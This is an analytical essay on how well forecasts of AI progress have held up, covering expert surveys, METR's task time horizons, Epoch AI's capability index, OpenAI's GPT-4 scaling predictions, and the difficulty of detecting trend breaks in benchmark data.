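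The forecast for 2030 came true about five years early, but the set of problems is very small. According to a reader's comment on the post, the set contained 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models had earlier solved only one each, though between them they solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time. If four such models took the test independently, at least one would do so about 18% of the time. The experts probably underestimated progress, but the size of their error is very uncertain.

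The panel has also forecast a broad measure, METR's task time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists predicted the longest horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public.

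On May 8, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already longer than the public's forecast and about 20 minutes short of the experts' median. The question stays open until the end of December 2026. Because it concerns the longest horizon so far, the experts' median can be at most about 20 minutes too high unless METR revises the figure, but it could be much too low.

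The experts' forecast implied steady growth, doubling about every seven months, but a single model doubled the record within three weeks. A smooth trend in a broad measure often averages over sudden jumps like this one, so the accuracy of a forecast for a particular date also depends on whether the next jump comes before or after it. The experts also expected growth to slow. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, which allows at least three years for a rise only slightly larger than the one they expected in the last eight months of 2026. These medians come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one expert's view.

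A forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made a similar mistake about the horizon at a 50% success rate. The mid-January forecast for the whole year already looked clearly too low by early March. The forecaster also predicted that AI systems wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. That prediction seemed to have failed too, but the case turned out to be more ambiguous because it is harder to say what would count.

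In both cases, forecasters were predicting a broad measure over a short period, the conditions under which forecasts are supposed to work best. They correctly expected the horizon to grow but underestimated how fast. They also had to predict when other people would finish and release new models.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Prediction is much easier for a developer who is training a model and knows its compute and training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of this kind that OpenAI made for GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law to the final losses of smaller models, measured on text from its own codebase, and the fit accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures.

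OpenAI also registered forecasts for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate.

For this group, OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the model's pass rates, meaning the share of its attempts at each problem that work, instead of the usual score. The logarithm makes early progress visible, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. But the same average logarithm can correspond to different scores. Suppose one model passes each of two problems 50% of the time, and another passes one 99% of the time and the other 1%. Both have an average pass rate of 50%, but their average logarithms, converted back to percentages, are 50% and about 10%. A forecaster would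 have to know how pass rates vary between problems to convert such a forecast into a score.

The method also needs problems that smaller models sometimes solve, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. OpenAI claims accuracy only where it could estimate pass rates well for several smaller models. The method's success is good evidence that a specific result can be predicted once it is measurably above zero.

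In the same report, OpenAI describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One was Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the right answer depends on the bet's expected value, meaning its average result over many repetitions. The prompt contains worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The model then gets a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value, such as one with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50 that happens to lose. The expected value is $85, so the bet was worth taking, but a model that has learned from the examples to look only at the outcome will answer that it wasn't.

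GPT-4 reversed the trend on this task, so anyone who had extended the line from smaller models would have wrongly predicted a decline. OpenAI doesn't report having made such a forecast, so this is an example of a broken trend rather than a failed prediction. Lourie and colleagues found the same kind of nonmonotonic pattern in smaller models. Within one model family, a developer can therefore predict performance on one specific task very well even though the existing trend on another is misleading.

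### Predicting scores from a description of the task

The forecasters described so far mostly predicted how future models would do on existing tests. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, studied the reverse problem of predicting how an existing model will do on a test the forecaster has never seen. In terms of Ho and colleagues' formula, this means estimating a new benchmark's difficulty before anyone has run it.

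The researchers used language models as forecasters. They collected 2,290 scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers and wrote a description of each test that left out the benchmark's name and all results. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted scores from 2025 papers using only these descriptions, with an average error of 14.8 points. The average error was 19.6 points for Qwen3-32B, an open model, and would have been 23.0 points for always guessing the average score of the whole set. In a small trial, seven doctoral students had an average error of 19.6 points on 140 predictions, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same items.

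GPT-5 gets some information from the descriptions, but an error of 15 points is too large for most uses. For example, if a developer wants to know whether a new test will be too easy and the forecast is 75%, the true score could plausibly be 60% or 90%.

It was easier to predict which of two tests would be harder. Park and colleagues paired subsets of the same benchmark that had been tested in the same paper with the same model and prompting method. GPT-5 ordered the pairs correctly much more often than chance, and did better when the scores differed more. One likely reason is that comparing two forecasts cancels the error they share. If the forecasts for two subsets have errors s + u₁ and s + u₂, the error in their difference is u₁ − u₂. So a forecaster who misjudges how strict the marking was can still rank the subsets correctly.

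There is a serious risk that GPT-5 had already seen the scores, since they were in published papers. When it could search the web freely, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable. The researchers therefore also tested GPT-5 on 79 results from newly published papers that search engines had not yet indexed. The average error was 15.0 points without searching and 14.1 with it, about the same as before, so memory of published results probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5's success. On the 23 predictions in which GPT-5 reported more than 50% confidence, the average error was 9.3 points.

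In about a third of the 100 worst cases that the researchers examined, GPT-5 predicted scores too close to those expected from guessing. In about another third, it underestimated how errors build up over several steps. A small misjudgement about single steps becomes a large error in the predicted score, as with answers that need ten correct tokens in a row.

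## Broad trends and single benchmarks over time

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and several well-known benchmarks cover the same months of 2025 and 2026, so we can compare how well forecasts of each would have done. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. The estimate uses data up to December 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro held the record with 154.7. Extending that trend by almost nine months gives a forecast of 165.6 for September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI scored Astra at 167, so the forecast was 1.4 points too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 12.3 points too low.

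### How steady the index was

The forecast doesn't depend much on the starting model. Epoch AI lists nine reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and December 2025. Adding 15 points a year to each model's score gives forecasts of 163.9 to 168.3 for Astra's release date. The same models helped to determine the rate, so the nine forecasts aren't independent successes.

The date of the forecast matters about as much, because the record rises in steps. On August 31 the record was still 162.5, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set in June. The line would have been 3 points too high that day and 1.4 points too low three days later. Both errors are within the uncertainty of the scores, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

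When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's task time horizon. On that conversion, an error of 3 points on a scale that reaches 167 is an error of about 50% in the length of task a model can complete.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, have also forecast the index. In a March 2026 copy of *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, they thought 170 to 175 was the most likely range, at 29%. They gave all lower scores combined a 38% chance and all higher scores 33%. The trend line reaches about 170.5 at the end of the year, so the traders roughly agreed with the trend but were far from sure of it.

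They also had to allow for changes to the index. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro's score later changed from 154.7 to 155.1. Epoch AI made a larger change in November 2026, when it moved the index to a Bayesian model, according to its *Our latest work*. Under its rules, the market uses whatever scores Epoch AI reports at the end of December, even after such a change. Globaia, a website that charts the index, gives a frontier score of 174 on an undated page, but it is unclear how comparable that figure is to the earlier ones.

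### Single benchmarks over the same months

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold, which makes the two scores comparable. A forecaster in March had one score close to zero, so there was no trend to extend.

Even a forecaster who waited until July would have struggled to predict Astra's score. Two models released that month had nearly the same ECI score but very different results from ARC Prize. GPT-5.6 Sol (ECI 161.1) scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 (ECI 161.6) scored 30.2%. Suppose the forecaster knew that Astra's ECI would be 167 and drew a sigmoid through two earlier results. A curve through Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol predicts 57% for Astra, which is 6 points too low, while a curve through Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 predicts 94%, which is 31 points too high. The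 forecaster could not have used the index to choose between them.

Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that one gain in general capability can affect different tasks unevenly. The scores on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, come from OpenAI's own tests, reported in *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 161.1 | 167 | |
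| ARC-AGI-3, Standard scaffold (%) | 7.8 | 62.7 | 20 times |
| OSWorld 2.0 (%) | 65.7 | 72.6 | 1.4 times |

A 6-point improvement on the index came with a rise of 55 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other. The change in odds corrects for the flattening of a sigmoid near its ends, so OSWorld 2.0 having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the difference.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems in that mathematics benchmark, also rose abruptly. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and OpenAI reports 98% for Astra. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven others between those results, but this explains little of the rise. A score of 5% means two or three solved problems. Even if the early models failed all 19 faulty problems only because of the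 faults, they solved less than 10% of the other 31.

Knowing Astra's general capability would not have been enough to predict this result either. The two points quoted earlier from the toy curve in *a benchmark is a sensor* imply a Tier 4 score of about 75% at an ECI of 167, which is more than 20 points from the actual score. The source warns readers to take its curves "with a huge grain of salt".

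ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath are extreme cases, known partly because scores on them rose so fast. The same models did poorly on other tests. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience, and reported that models struggled with it. Benchmarks also don't build up much of a record, because they tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. FrontierMath's Tier 4 took about 14 months, so a forecaster who waited for a clear trend would have had little time left to use it.

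### When the broad trend changes pace

The trend that held in 2026 was fairly new. Ho and colleagues date its start to April 2024, when the frontier's rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 2.65. A forecast that extended the old rate would have fallen short by another 0.337 units each year.

Ho and colleagues convert capability C into METR's task time horizon, in minutes, with the formula

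time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

An error in C therefore multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × error). The table applies this to the old rate. The last column is for a benchmark on which the forecaster expected a score of 50%, with a slope of 5 as in an earlier example.

| Months after the change | Error in capability (units) | Actual time horizon ÷ forecast | Actual score where the forecast was 50% |
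|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 60% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 1.9 | 70% |
| 12 | 0.34 | 3.5 | 84% |
| 24 | 0.67 | 12 | 97% |

After three months, the forecast of general capability (C) is off by less than half the gap between the first and tenth models in the ranking by Ho and colleagues, an error hardly anyone would notice. After a year, the actual time horizon, measured in task length, is 3.5 times the forecast. The error in C grows in proportion to the forecast horizon, while the error in task length grows exponentially. On the single benchmark, most of the error arises in the first year, because the score reaches its ceiling after that.

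The contrast may have been smaller than these figures suggest, because Ho and colleagues found the date by searching for the break that best fitted the data. Such a search tends to pick the point where chance makes the change look largest.

Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for changes of this kind. When Ho and colleagues fit a single line to the whole series, they get 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The rate they find after April 2024, 0.689, is outside that interval. From the single line, they forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The same conversion would give roughly 79 weeks if progress continued at 0.689 units a year, and about 2 weeks at the old rate of 0.352, both outside the forecast interval.

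False alarms make it hard to detect a change early and switch to a new trend line. The detection method that Ho and colleagues tested raised them in 38% of simulated series with no change. If the rate doubled in one out of five periods and the method always detected it, 100 periods would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the series. Under the same assumptions, between 64% and 32% of alarms would be correct.

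Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Detecting an acceleration may also be harder in practice than in the simulations, where progress changed speed at a single moment. Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration could be more gradual.

### METR's series and the choice of starting point

Forecasting METR's task time horizon from an old trend would have gone wrong within nine months. In early 2025, METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months (207 days). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, so the forecast is

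60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes

METR measured 320 minutes, a little more than twice the forecast. On the old trend, models would have reached that level about seven and a half months later.

This calculation treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as exactly on the trend. If its measured horizon was 30% below the trend, every forecast from it will be 30% too low, even if the growth rate is accurate. The next table uses the same 207-day doubling time to forecast Opus 4.5 from other models.

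| Starting model | Its time horizon (minutes) | Days before Opus 4.5 | Forecast for Opus 4.5 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 986 | 95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 273 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 186 | 188 |
| o3 | 121 | 222 | 254 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 109 | 308 |

The forecasts differ more than threefold. The forecast that starts from GPT-5 is almost right, partly because it covers only 109 days and partly because GPT-5 was well above the old trend. Fitting a line to many models is safer because the deviations of individual models partly cancel out.

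Measurement error adds to the problem. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 32 to 106 minutes, which alone would put the forecast anywhere from 80 to 264 minutes. That range overlaps the interval for Opus 4.5, which is 170 to 729 minutes, so the results for these two models aren't enough to establish that the trend had changed.

With more models in the data, a change in the growth rate looks likely, but the estimated rate depends on where the series starts. METR's doubling time is 196 days for the series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the time horizon by about 3.6, 6.9 and 17. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, puts recent growth at about 10 times a year, against about 3 times before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful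 attempts) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. That forecast depends on a theory of what caused the acceleration, and fitting a line to the data doesn't identify the cause.

METR also revised its data in January 2026, enlarging the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moving the tests to different software. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. With lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

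Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described a mistake in the statistical model. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. METR had first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. The corrected estimate is about 12 hours.

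The longest tasks are the least certain part of the measure. The January set has 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. If it overestimated most of those times by half, the horizons of the best models would be too long by a similar proportion, and adding more models would not correct the error.

METR also has too few tasks that the best models fail. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, every 6 points of a model's overall score on the tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of its horizon. A model that passed 88% of the tasks could therefore double its horizon only about twice more before it passed them all. As models approach that limit, it becomes harder to tell from the series whether progress has slowed or sped up.

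A model near the limit of METR's test can do better on it and get a lower score. METR fits a sigmoid relating each model's chance of success to task length, and the model's horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%. According to the essay, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter length.

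### Does capability have a natural scale?

All these growth rates assume that one point is the same increase in capability anywhere on the scale. The same essay argues that temperature has this property but no measure of AI capability does. The ECI rises in nearly a straight line while METR's horizons rise exponentially, but the essay treats them as essentially the same trend on two different scales. If the horizon were a literal measure of capability, the advance from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes after METR's correction) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

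The argument is persuasive about the word "capability", but it matters less for forecasts. Suppose someone redraws the index so that each point above 128 counts as half a point. The frontier would then rise by about 8 points a year both before and after April 2024. But nobody in April 2024 had a reason to redraw the scale at 128. A forecaster extending the old rate of 8 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 would have expected a score of 150 in early 2027. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Redrawing the scale changes neither date, so the forecast is about a year and a half late on any scale.

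A more specific objection in the essay is that a shared feature of the tests may have caused the acceleration in both series. On this argument, METR's series combines very short tasks with longer ones that resemble chains of short steps. Steady improvement on single steps shows up as faster improvement on the longer tasks, as it does with answers that need ten correct tokens in a row. METR's trend accelerates at about the point where models move from the very short tasks to the longer ones.

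The essay's objection to the ECI concerns the many benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onward. Most test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning, and their scores rise with capability about 1.5 times as steeply as scores on older benchmarks. The index estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for the difference in steepness, so the objection is stronger when it concerns the choice of subjects. If the new tests favour what reasoning models do well, those models will look better on a supposedly general scale.

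Epoch AI's list of scores allows a rough check because it includes models without reasoning training. The best score among these models rose from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 127.6 (GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024), or about 1.3 points a year, and then to 137.6 (GPT-4.5, February 2025), or about 11 points a year. Progress among these models also sped up, which reasoning models can't directly explain. A change in the tests could explain this, as could better training data and methods.

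The slow start is also uncertain. GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models and kept the record for almost a year, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for its score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were near the bottom of that range, progress in the following year would have been much faster than it looks.

WeirdML, the machine-learning benchmark without a visible acceleration, doesn't settle the matter. The essay treats it as a rough control because it is a single benchmark whose scores rise less steeply with capability. But the lack of acceleration also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers hadn't trained models for its unusual conditions. A better test would be to recalculate the index using only benchmarks from before 2024, although the newest models may score too close to 100% on most of them for this to be informative.

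A single scale can also hide differences in when AI reaches human level on different kinds of tasks. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates that the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist at agent work around the summer of 2026. On abstract puzzles, its straight-line trend passes the top human groups only in 2027 and 2028. Some runs of the statistical model move these dates by months or years.

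Even a perfect forecast of the index would not tell us what the models can do at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores.
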